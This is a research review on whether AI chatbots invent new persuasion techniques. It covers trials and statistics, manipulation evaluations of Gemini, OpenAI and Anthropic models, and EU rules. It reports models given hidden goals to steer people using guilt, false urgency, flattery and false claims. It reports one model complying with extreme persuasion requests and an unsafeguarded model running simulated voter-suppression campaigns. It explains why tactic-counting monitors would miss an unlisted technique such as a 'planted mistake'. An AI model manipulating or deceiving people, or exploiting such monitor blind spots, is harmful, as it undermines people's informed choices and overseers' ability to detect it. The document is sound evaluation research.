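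Three patterns are left. The team writes a page of instructions for each, adds some examples, and gives them to a different chatbot and ten volunteers. Coders check whether these new persuaders do what the instructions describe. For one pattern, none of them do. That pattern may have been a quirk of the first chatbot's style rather than a technique, or the instructions may have been bad.

The examples matter because people can often do things they can't describe. In Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, 15 of the groups started with three programs among their members, and later participants learned by copying a successful player from the previous round. The strategy of accepting losses lasted to the end in 9 of these groups, but in each round only about 30% to 50% of the people in them mentioned it when they wrote down how they had played.

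Examples may not be enough either. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) found little sign that professional Go players improved while they could see only AlphaGo's moves. The players improved after free programs began to show ratings for alternative moves.

### The trial

A randomised trial tests the two surviving patterns on new listeners. The same chatbot talks to everyone, with the same facts and at about the same length. It uses the planted mistake with one group and the most effective known technique with another. If the comparison group had no conversation, the trial couldn't separate the effect of the planted mistake from the effect of any decent conversation.

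Without randomisation, a pattern in the transcripts can easily mislead. Sengupta and colleagues cite speeches in the US Congress, where earlier methods had identified the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" as a sign of a Republican speaker. It was actually a sign of the majority party, and its link to Republicans reversed in other sessions. Similarly, the hearing-test chatbot might plant its mistakes mostly with talkative listeners, who were more likely to book anyway.

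A common rule for the size of such a trial rounds the multiplier in the earlier sample-size calculation up to 16:

n per group = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

With the same standard deviation of 20 points, detecting an advantage of 2 points requires 16 × (20 / 2)² = 1,600 people per group, and detecting an advantage of 1 point requires 6,400. By the same rule, 92 people per group would be enough to detect the average effect of 8.34 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured against a control group. Showing that a model persuades therefore takes far fewer people than showing that one of its techniques beats the best old one.

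Suppose the team recruits 1,600 people per group, and the average rating afterwards is 63.1 with the planted mistake and 61.0 with the known technique. The difference is 2.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 3.5, so the planted mistake probably has a real advantage, though perhaps a small one. If the averages had been equal, the planted mistake could still be new, but the team would have no evidence that it was better than what people already had. A trial with 200 people per group would provide little evidence either way, because it could reliably detect only differences of about 5.7 points or more.

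A team might skip the reading and test all 20 patterns. If none of them worked but each had a 5% chance of appearing to, one would pass on average, and the chance of at least one passing would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Dividing the threshold by 20 corrects for this, but it nearly doubles the number of people needed to detect a 2-point difference, to about 3,000 per group.

Finally, the team repeats the trial on topics that the chatbot has never handled. This also guards against luck, since a useless pattern with a 5% chance of passing one trial would pass two only once in 400 times. The planted mistake's advantage is 1.9 points when the chatbot encourages people to make a will and 1.6 points when it encourages them to have their boiler serviced, but 0.1 points on whether to reintroduce wolves to Scotland.

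If the planted mistake had failed on every new topic, the team would have found a good script for hearing tests rather than a technique. It seems to work for errands, where listeners know the practical details and can correct them. It may not work for policy questions, although a trial of this size can't rule out a one-point advantage there.

### What researchers have learned from Go and chess

Novelty is easier to measure in games because the records are much better. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. In each game, they found the first move that made the sequence differ from every earlier game on record. If the first nine moves had been played before but the tenth had never followed them, the tenth was the novel move. They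 rated a game as more novel the earlier this move came.

As the record grows, the novel move should tend to come later, and for decades it did. After Go programs overtook people in 2016 and 2017, players began to leave the known sequences sooner. The researchers also used a program to rate each move by how much it reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Before the programs arrived, novel moves were about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards both kinds improved, but novel moves improved almost twice as much, closing most of the gap.

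Players might have been copying moves they had seen the programs make. To check this, the researchers added 600,000 moves by a program to the record, as if the program had played them just before programs overtook people. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

Beheim used the same archive and found much less change, partly because he looked at families of openings instead of exact sequences. When he mapped games by the similarity of their first 50 moves, human play after AlphaGo formed no new clusters. The results are compatible because an exact sequence is much more likely to be new than a broad family of openings. By move 21, 99% of games differ from every earlier one. Similarly, whether a persuasion technique counts as new depends on whether we compare it with a short list of broad techniques or a long list of specific ones.

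Comparing exact sequences would be useless for persuasion, because almost every conversation contains a sentence that nobody has written before. Researchers could instead compare what fundraisers wrote before and after chatbots became common, then add a large sample of chatbot messages to the older record to see which of the fundraisers' new habits came from the chatbots. But no archive of persuasion is nearly as complete as the one for Go, and no program can rate a sales pitch as reliably as a Go move. The closest equivalent is a reward model, which can be wrong about how people will react.

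In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied a chess program that had learned entirely by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

They then used earlier versions of AlphaZero as pupils. They kept a concept only if a pupil that didn't already know it could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. Requiring that the pupil not already know the concept eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, the researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from the patterns in human games and from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed 27.1% of those that remained.

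Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards, and each of them improved. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because no comparison group of grandmasters studied other puzzles. Some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves.

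Nobody described the concepts to the grandmasters in words. Schut and colleagues point out that any such description will resemble existing ideas, because words are tied to those ideas. One concept was to provoke a weakness in the opponent's pawns and later give up the queen for a long-term advantage. Chess players know both ideas, but a grandmaster called a plan based on the same concept "not natural". A description could also make the planted mistake sound familiar. If the team described it to salespeople as "getting customers to talk themselves into it", they would all say they had been doing it for years, so it is better to show them the transcripts.

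Teaching by example should also work for persuasion, if a comparison group of fundraisers studies equally successful conversations without the planted mistake. The test for novelty would be harder to apply to a language model because, unlike AlphaZero, it learned from human examples. Scoring would also be slower. Researchers can check a grandmaster's answer against AlphaZero's immediately, but they would need thousands of listeners to find out whether a fundraiser had become a point or two more persuasive.

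## Do developers' and regulators' tests look for new techniques?

AI companies test some of their models for persuasion or manipulation before releasing them, but none of their published tests checks whether a technique is new. The companies want to know whether a model is dangerous, which it can be even if it uses only old methods such as blackmail. Their tests count manipulative tactics that researchers have already named, measure how many people change their minds, or score how well a model runs a propaganda campaign. Some of the tests collect data that would help determine whether a technique is new.

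### Google DeepMind's experiments

In one of the most detailed tests, Google DeepMind researchers ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), covered public policy, investment and health. Participants considered, for example, whether police should use live facial recognition, how to split an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two sleep supplements they preferred.

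Participants rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. About a third learned from flip cards that favoured one side, and the rest chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. The researchers always gave Gemini a hidden goal, such as getting people to put more money in the risky fund. For half of the participants who chatted with Gemini, they told it to use particular manipulative tactics ("explicit steering"). For the other half, they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation ("non-explicit steering").

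The researchers then asked participants to back their views with money. Participants could donate part of a bonus to a campaign group, stake a bonus on their chosen funds, or give up part of a bonus for a trial of their preferred supplement. They learned afterwards that the groups, funds and supplements were all invented.

The percentages below come from the counts Akbulut and colleagues report. "Switched sides" covers only people who started on the side opposite the one the cards or the model promoted.

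| Outcome | Flip cards | Gemini, not told to manipulate | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides: policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched sides: investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched sides: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money: policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money: investment | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The study reports these results as odds ratios, which can make the effect look larger. On investment, when Gemini was told to manipulate, 327 people switched sides and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 327 / 175 = 1.87. With flip cards, the odds were 153 / 282 = 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87 / 0.54, or about 3.4, although the share of people who switched did not quite double.

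Gemini had its largest effects on investment. Among people who already leaned towards the fund it was promoting, 42% moved at least half their remaining money into that fund when Gemini had no instructions to manipulate, compared with 17% of those who read the cards. Some of this difference may come from ordinary teaching, since people can ask a chatbot, but not a card, to explain a fund. On policy and health, the differences in how many people committed money were small enough to be due to chance.

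The cards sometimes worked better than the chatbot on health. Participants found Gemini repetitive on this subject and less knowledgeable than on the others. The health cards were also made to look like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, which may have made them unusually convincing. A model's measured persuasiveness therefore depends partly on what researchers compare it with.

Test results also depend on the audience. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons. Anyone testing a possible new technique would need to repeat the trial in several countries and on several topics.

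### Tactics and results

The researchers also counted how often Gemini used manipulative tactics, or "cues". A language model checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The eight cues come from the earlier work by El-Sayed and colleagues, and outside experts helped choose them.

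Gemini used at least one of the eight tactics in 30.3% of its replies when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% without them. But the share of people who switched sides on policy was only about three percentage points higher with the instructions, and donations were almost identical.

The extra tactics may still have had an effect. With roughly 500 people in each group who could have switched, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 9 points, and the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about nine points or more. On health, telling Gemini to manipulate clearly raised the share who switched, from 41% to 55%, but the researchers did not count tactics in those conversations. The results do show that the number of tactics is a poor guide to how many people will change their minds.

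One reason may be that some tactics backfire. People were less likely to shift in the direction Gemini was pushing in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. A combined count of all eight tactics would hide this. But these are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made. Gemini may have used fear mostly when people were already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

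The count is also unreliable in difficult cases. On clear examples, the model that did the counting agreed with experts 95% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged, it agreed with human labellers only 57% of the time. Among the human labellers, ordinary people and experts also did not agree well on what counted as manipulation.

When Gemini had no instructions to manipulate, 91% of its replies contained none of the eight tactics. People still changed their minds more often after these conversations than after reading the cards. Ordinary facts and arguments probably explain most of this difference, but if Gemini had also used an unlisted technique, the count would not have included it.

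Suppose a later version of Gemini discovers the planted mistake from the hearing-test example, in which a chatbot gets a small detail wrong so that the listener will correct it. "The clinic is presumably closed at weekends" contains no guilt, fear, false promise or pressure, so the checker would not flag it. If the technique worked, the researchers might see the share of people who switch sides rise from 46% to 58%, while the number of listed tactics the checker found stayed the same.

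They would then know that something had changed, but the new version might simply have better facts or write longer replies. To find out, they would have to read the conversations, perhaps starting with people who switched sides even though the checker found nothing. They could then test any recurring pattern with the searches and trials described earlier. They would probably miss a technique that made only three more people in every hundred switch, because a difference that small could easily be due to chance in an experiment of this size.

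Akbulut and colleagues say they aim to release their data, so other researchers could look for unlisted patterns in it. Conversations with real people would be especially useful for this, because Gemini evidently behaves differently with simulated people, and a search that relied on them could be misleading. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated ones, the share of replies with a listed tactic rose from 8.8% to 22.3% without instructions to manipulate, and from 30.3% to 64.5% with such instructions.

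### OpenAI's older test

OpenAI used to compare its models with people who post on ChangeMyView, the Reddit debating forum. The models wrote arguments like those on the forum, and paid raters judged how good they were. The raters judged GPT-4o's arguments to be better than about 78% of the human ones, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). The human writers had chosen to post on a forum devoted to changing minds, so they were probably more persuasive than the average person.

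This test is even less suited to finding new techniques. The raters scored whole arguments, so the scores could not show what made an argument good. They also judged how persuasive an argument seemed rather than whether it persuaded them. A technique that works because people don't notice it might therefore score badly. For instance, a rater who saw the planted mistake would probably mark the model down for getting the clinic's opening hours wrong.

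The forum's own users may also react differently from paid raters. Linch puts GPT-4o at the 98th percentile in the covert experiment on the forum, but that experiment counted changed minds, so the two percentiles measure different things.

### How the companies' rules have changed

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) set out how the company would test for severe risks, with persuasion as one of four categories. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion, which did not prevent its release, according to ConductAtlas' *Persuasion and Influence Operations Risk*.

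In April 2025 OpenAI changed the framework to stop assessing models for persuasion before release. It said it would look for manipulation after release instead, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) accordingly gives risk ratings for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement.

Monitoring models after release gives OpenAI far more real conversations to study than any experiment could produce. But if its monitors look only for known kinds of manipulation, they will miss new techniques, just as a test limited to a list of eight tactics would. They would also have to find out whether users had changed their minds, which people rarely tell a chatbot.

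By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes situations. In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) still called this level exploratory, but said it based its tests of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, keeps harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

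The definition depends on how much people change and how much harm could follow, which makes sense for a safety rule. But a model's result on this test provides almost no evidence of whether it has invented a technique. A model could reach the level using only flattery and false urgency, if it used them well enough on enough people, while one that invented a gentle new way of persuading people to floss would fall far below it.

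The same limitation applies to the results for newer models. According to the blogger Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's safety report for that model names three thresholds it might be approaching, for cyberattacks, biological information and evading human oversight. Harmful manipulation is not among them, although Google's framework still covers it. Even if Argon had been close to the manipulation threshold, Google would have learned that it was good at changing minds, but not how it did so. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, as one of three dual-use capabilities.

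### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of "subliminal techniques" and of purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, also requires actual or likely significant harm.

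The Act contains no list of forbidden techniques, so a company could not defend a new one by saying that nobody had described it before. Using the planted mistake to get people to book a hearing test would probably be legal, because it does them little harm. The ban might apply if a lender's chatbot used it to sell ruinous loans. But a regulator would first have to notice the technique and then show that it had impaired people's decisions. Showing this for a technique nobody recognises could require a trial much like the one described earlier.

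The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. Akbulut and colleagues note that the Code and the EU's AI Act both define harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. They argue that tests before release should also look at the model's methods, because developers can reliably observe a model's behaviour at that stage and because attempts at manipulation can harm people even when they fail. However, Akbulut and colleagues could themselves look only for methods on their list.

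### Anthropic's propaganda test

Anthropic's compliance framework for rules such as the EU Code divides harmful manipulation into two tiers. A model reaches the first if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches the second if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

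Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes a test in which the model runs a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media. The model opens accounts, writes posts and tracks the results, while the simulation bans some of its accounts and limits how often it can post. In one scenario, it tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it looks for divisions between groups and writes emotional messages to inflame them. Anthropic uses a version of the model with less safety training because the finished models refuse both tasks.

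This version scored 29.5 out of 32 on discouraging voters and 28.5 on inflaming divisions. The corresponding version of Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, scored 23.5 and 26. Anthropic says the new scores are in the range it associates with the second tier, but it calls the result inconclusive. The scores are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. Claude also simulated the targets, so the test could not show whether real people would trust the model or still hold their new beliefs later.

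Both problems would make a new technique hard to find. If a model already scores near the maximum, even a very effective new technique could add only a few points. A new technique might also work only on other copies of Claude, and one that would fool people could fail on the simulated users. Anthropic says it is developing a more realistic test.

A model's refusal to run a harmful persuasion campaign is useful for safety but provides no evidence about what techniques it knows. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested whether recent models would try to persuade people of extreme positions, including on radicalisation. The GPT and Claude models almost never agreed, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Researchers can therefore read Gemini's attempts, though it may be no more inventive than the other models.

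## Which techniques do models use when left to choose?

If a model knew a better way to persuade than the known techniques, it should do best when nobody tells it which technique to use. Hackenburg and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this, although they designed it to rank known techniques. In some conversations, they told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. In others, they also told it to use a specific strategy, such as storytelling, moral reframing (presenting an issue in terms of the listener's own values) or deep canvassing, in which door-to-door campaigners ask about people's experiences and listen without judging.

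Models left to choose their own technique were more persuasive than models told to use moral reframing or deep canvassing, but less persuasive than models told to supply facts and evidence. The facts-and-evidence prompt moved listeners by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for free choice, and the next-best strategy beat free choice by 1.37 points. The models were therefore not making full use of the best ordinary technique, which is hard to reconcile with their having a secret one that works better.

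### Facts in bulk

The researchers also measured claim density, the number of checkable claims a model made in a conversation. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more people, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when prompted to give information and fewer than 10 when prompted to do anything else. Across all conditions, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

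This doesn't prove the claims themselves persuaded people. The researchers randomised the prompts rather than the number of claims, and a model that supplies many facts may also sound more expert. The correlation between density and persuasiveness across strategies was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99 because there were so few strategies to compare.

Hackenburg and colleagues used language models and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A plausible reason is that a model pushed to give more facts runs short of true ones that support its side. Inventing evidence is also an old persuasion technique. A listener who hears 25 claims in nine minutes has little chance of checking them.

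### Size, personal details and extra training

The researchers varied other things besides prompts. The gains below are in percentage points, each listed next to the effect it is measured against.

| Change | Gain | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for information | 2.29 | 8.34 |
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Personal details about the listener | 0.43 | 8.5 |
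| Reward model, with downloadable models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but what developers did after pretraining could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.76 points and the August 2024 version by 8.62, although the two are probably the same size. Grok-3, which is probably much larger than either, shifted them by 9.05. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the two versions, so they can't tell whether the newer one had better facts, was more polite or used a less familiar technique.

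The researchers' own extra training gave mixed results. Models trained to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations gained only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. This fits the earlier argument that a model that copies successful attempts also copies their mistakes. Using the reward model, itself a version of GPT-4o, to choose among drafts worked much better. It raised a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

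If anything unfamiliar found its way into these experiments, the reward model is the likeliest route. It was free to favour whatever moved people, whether or not a theory of persuasion had a name for it. With the downloadable models it favoured slightly more facts, adding 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would explain

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points

of the 2.32-point gain. The calculation is rough, because the 0.30 comes from comparing prompts, but it leaves about two points that the number of claims does not explain. Better-chosen facts, clearer wording or better timing could account for them, and so could a tactic that nobody counted.

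The rejected drafts could help settle this, because the model wrote them for the same listener at the same moment as the reply that the program sent. Researchers could look for what distinguishes the chosen drafts from the rejected ones, without starting from a list of techniques. Anything they found would be something the model already wrote occasionally, though perhaps too rarely for anyone to notice.

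Personal details about the listener helped surprisingly little. The researchers tried giving the model the listener's initial rating and reasons, training it on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, and training a reward model that used all of this information. None of these methods added more than a point. A model can learn a lot about someone during a conversation, so the extra details may have been partly redundant.

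### What models do in everyday conversation

In all these conversations the model had instructions to persuade, but Poungpeth and colleagues looked at what models do when someone simply asks for help. They took questions from 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics and mental health, or asking for simple explanations, and had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, discuss them with simulated users. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also one of the five, then labelled the replies using Zeng's 40 techniques.

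All but three of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, and 35 of the 40 techniques appeared at least once. Logical appeal was by far the most common, in 69% of replies, followed by framing in 34%. These figures reflect the breadth of the list more than any tendency to persuade, since even a good explanation of why the sky is blue could count as a logical appeal.

The choice of technique depended heavily on the topic. Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% overall. It depended much less on the simulated user's manner, and logic remained the most common technique whether the user was arguing, venting or telling a story. Claude used more evidence than the other models, GPT-5 more framing, and Qwen3, a Chinese model, more affirmation and positive emotion. All of these are recognisable human styles, and the differences presumably come from how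 each developer trained its model.

For comparison, the researchers labelled 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. Only 63% contained any technique on the list. People appealed to logic much less often than the models did, in 23% of comments, and appealed more often to negative emotions or their own experience. They used 27 techniques, and the models used all of these except threats. Another nine techniques appeared only in the models' replies, but all nine came from a list of techniques that humans use. They are also weak evidence that the models have a greater range, since there were about 20 times as many model replies in which a rare technique could appear.

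When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the models mostly relied more on the techniques they already used. Logical appeals rose to 77% of replies, and framing rose by 18 percentage points. "Reflective thinking", which means helping people to examine their own reasons, fell from about 21% of replies to under 4%. If a user asks whether to leave a job, a model might ordinarily ask what they want from work, but a model told to persuade would be more likely to start arguing for leaving right away.

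This study is poorly suited to finding a new technique, even if there were one, because its two expert annotators agreed less on rare techniques. Their agreement score was 0.85, where 1 is perfect, when every label counted equally. It fell to 0.60 when every technique counted equally, which gives rare techniques as much weight as common ones. A new tactic would almost certainly be rare at first. The study also used simulated users.

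Chatbots showed a similar preference for facts in conversations with real voters. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had chatbots argue for candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They coded the conversations and found that the chatbots relied mainly on politeness and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. When they stopped a chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive. This result is stronger evidence than a count of techniques, because it shows how much the chatbot's persuasiveness depended on facts. Some of the evidence the chatbots gave was false, and in all three countries they made more inaccurate claims when they supported candidates on the right.

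### Flattery and mathematics

Lists drawn from human persuasion may miss techniques that are peculiar to AI. Jones and colleagues' list is less likely to have this problem, because they developed it from conversations in which the persuader was a model. In their experiments, an adviser tried to convince people of an answer to a reasoning question, such as whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone drops a rock from a floating canoe into the water. The researchers assigned the answer, which was often wrong, and allowed the models to lie.

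Two human raters applied 50 candidate strategies to about 140 conversations. The researchers dropped the strategies that never appeared or that the raters could not agree on, and merged the remaining 25 into 14 categories. GPT-5.5 then labelled all 3,563 conversations.

Ten of the categories describe the persuader's behaviour: mathematics, scientific or logical principles, analogy, authority, acknowledging the other person's point, flattery, personal questions, false statements, misleading statements and giving in. All ten are familiar. But half of the candidate categories were dropped, and raters are especially likely to disagree about a tactic they have never seen before.

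In the last experiment, some advisers were ordinary people and the rest were GPT-5, which was more successful. GPT-5 used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the human advisers, and also made more use of principles, analogies, acknowledgement and flattery. Its messages were about four times as long, so it had more room for all of these. The list of techniques may also have missed some of what the human advisers did, because it was developed without their conversations.

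When arguing for the correct answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One person claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. When the assigned answer was wrong, both kinds of adviser nearly always said something false. Much of the difference between them seems to come from knowledge, since someone who can't do a calculation can't use it to persuade.

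Flattery had the strongest link with success. The odds of persuading someone were 1.83 times as high in conversations where the model complimented the listener's intelligence, after adjusting for the other strategies. For a listener who would otherwise have agreed 70% of the time, the odds would rise from 2.33 (0.70 / 0.30) to 4.27, a probability of about 81%.

The listener's agreement could instead have led to the flattery, because a model may say "great thinking!" after the listener has started to agree. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the model's first message and adjusted for how the listener opened the conversation, including whether the listener disagreed. The link became stronger, with odds 2.49 times as high. The model could still have been responding to something unmeasured in the opening, and only an experiment that randomly assigned flattery could rule this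 out.

The models may not have chosen flattery entirely freely either. The prompt in the first experiment told GPT-4.5 to build rapport and reminded it that it needed the listener's trust. On comparable questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in only 8%. Flattery may help, but GPT-5 evidently didn't depend on it, since it still outdid the human advisers.

### A hidden goal, with and without a list of tactics

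Another way to study free choice is to compare a model given only a goal with one also given a manual of manipulation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly this comparison, using GPT-4o and 233 people. Participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent for at least ten turns.

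One agent tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same goal plus a list of established tactics, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency. With purchases, people switched to a harmful option in 28% of cases after talking to the helpful agent, 61% after talking to the agent with only the hidden goal, and 60% after talking to the agent that also had the list. (The study's abstract gives 36% and 62% for the first two.) With emotional problems, the figures were 13%, 42% and 42%.

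GPT-4o may have found methods of its own that were as good as the psychologists', or it may have already learned the psychologists' methods in training, so the list added nothing new.

The evidence suggests that models already know these techniques before anyone gives them a list. Guilt trips and false urgency are common in the text that language models train on. Poungpeth and colleagues saw 35 of Zeng's 40 techniques in models that had not been told to persuade, so models don't need a list to use the techniques on it. Sabour and colleagues also found that the agent with the list seldom departed from it. Only 1.4% of its replies about purchases and 2.9% of those about emotional problems fell under "others", and these mostly reassured people or reinforced what they already thought.

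The agent without the list also had more than "only a goal." Its prompt included the participant's personality scores, awarded it 100 points for reaching the hidden goal, and told it to reason about the participant's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. This is close to an instruction to manipulate, although it doesn't use the vocabulary of manipulation.

The tactics may also have hardly mattered for either agent. The products were invented and had no brand names, so participants had little to go on except a short description and a confident adviser. Biased advice alone might have been enough to sway them. The list of tactics may even have made participants more suspicious, since 29% of those who discussed purchases with the agent that had it mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the agent without it.

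The experiment also doesn't show that the two agents were equally good. The purchase percentages correspond to 38 people per manipulative agent, each making three decisions. Even if we treat all 114 decisions as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding the list runs from about 14 points worse to 11 points better, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

To separate the two readings, researchers could label the messages from the agent that had no list and count how many fit no known tactic. In a more demanding test, they could train a small model on text with as much manipulation as possible removed, and then give it the goal. If that model steered people just as well, prior knowledge would be a much weaker explanation.

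### Persuading people without working out what they think

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, works out what a listener knows and wants before choosing what to say, as a skilled persuader might be expected to. Theory of mind is the ability to understand others' behaviour in terms of what they believe and want. "Planning" theory of mind means using that understanding to decide how to change someone's beliefs.

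In the game, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Suppose the proposals concern AI, and the persuader wants A while the listener starts out preferring C. The persuader should mention that A speeds up development, which the listener likes, and that C makes AI less safe. But the persuader should say nothing about B, because the listener would prefer it to A or C if they knew everything about it.

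There are nine facts in all. The listener must learn two of them, must not learn two others, and can safely hear the remaining five. If a persuader picks a fact at random n times, possibly repeating itself, its chance of success is

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then including both necessary ones. The result peaks at 7.5% when n is 6. Saying more makes the persuader more likely to reveal a harmful fact, so giving a lot of information, which worked so well in political conversations, is a bad strategy here.

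In the first experiment, the listener was a simple program that always chose the best proposal for itself, given the facts it had. It disclosed those facts and its preferences only when asked. When the researchers showed persuaders this information, o3 succeeded in 65% of games and people in 22%. When persuaders had to ask for it, o3 succeeded in 6% and people in 29%. In these games, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and revealed more facts, an average of 5.3 compared with 2.5. It succeeded about as often as it would have by choosing facts at random.

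In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the program with human listeners, who played someone with assigned preferences and could earn a bonus for choosing well. When the persuaders couldn't see what the listener knew or wanted, o3 succeeded in 51% of games and human persuaders in 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. o3 had a clear lead, 66% to 35%, when the researchers showed the persuaders this information.

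In the third experiment, listeners acted on their own preferences. Without the information, o3 succeeded in 43% of games and human persuaders in 37%. With it, o3 succeeded in 94% and humans in 54%. The 94% comes from only 18 games, and Moore and colleagues excluded more than half of all the games they collected, mostly because the listener's first choice didn't match their stated preferences. But among persuaders with the information, o3 still did better than people when the researchers relaxed the exclusions.

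So o3 could persuade people with an approach that failed against the program. The researchers checked this by working out what the program would have chosen after each conversation in the second experiment. When o3 couldn't see the listener's knowledge and preferences, it convinced 51% of the people, but the facts it disclosed would have convinced the program only 2% of the time.

The listeners in that experiment seem to have been helpful rather than gullible, so a gap that large need not mean that o3 used a hidden psychological trick. They almost never ended up with a worse proposal than the program would have chosen, and in 19% of games they got a better one. People often volunteer what they care about, so o3 hardly had to ask. When two proposals looked equally good, the listeners may also have been happy to pick the one the persuader preferred, whereas the program always stuck with its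 original choice.

In the third experiment, o3 could also change what people valued. In one conversation it apparently argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, so someone who wanted safety might prefer looser ones. This is reframing, a technique politicians have long used.

The experiment shows that a model can outperform people at persuasion without being especially good at working out what others are thinking. But o3's failure against the program doesn't prove that it lacks theory of mind. It may have struggled to plan over several turns, or to deal with canned replies that were unlike ordinary conversation. Newer models may also ask better questions.

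### How new is any of this?

New arguments, the lowest of the four grades of novelty, are probably common in these conversations. A model that makes 25 claims at a time on 707 political issues is bound to make some that nobody has put quite that way before, especially if it fabricates some of them. But supplying evidence is a known technique, no matter how much the model supplies.

A new combination or order of techniques is harder to rule out, because the labels mostly ignore order. The best lead is the part of the reward model's gain, about two points, that extra claims don't explain, because choosing a reply at every turn could produce an unusual sequence that nobody designed.

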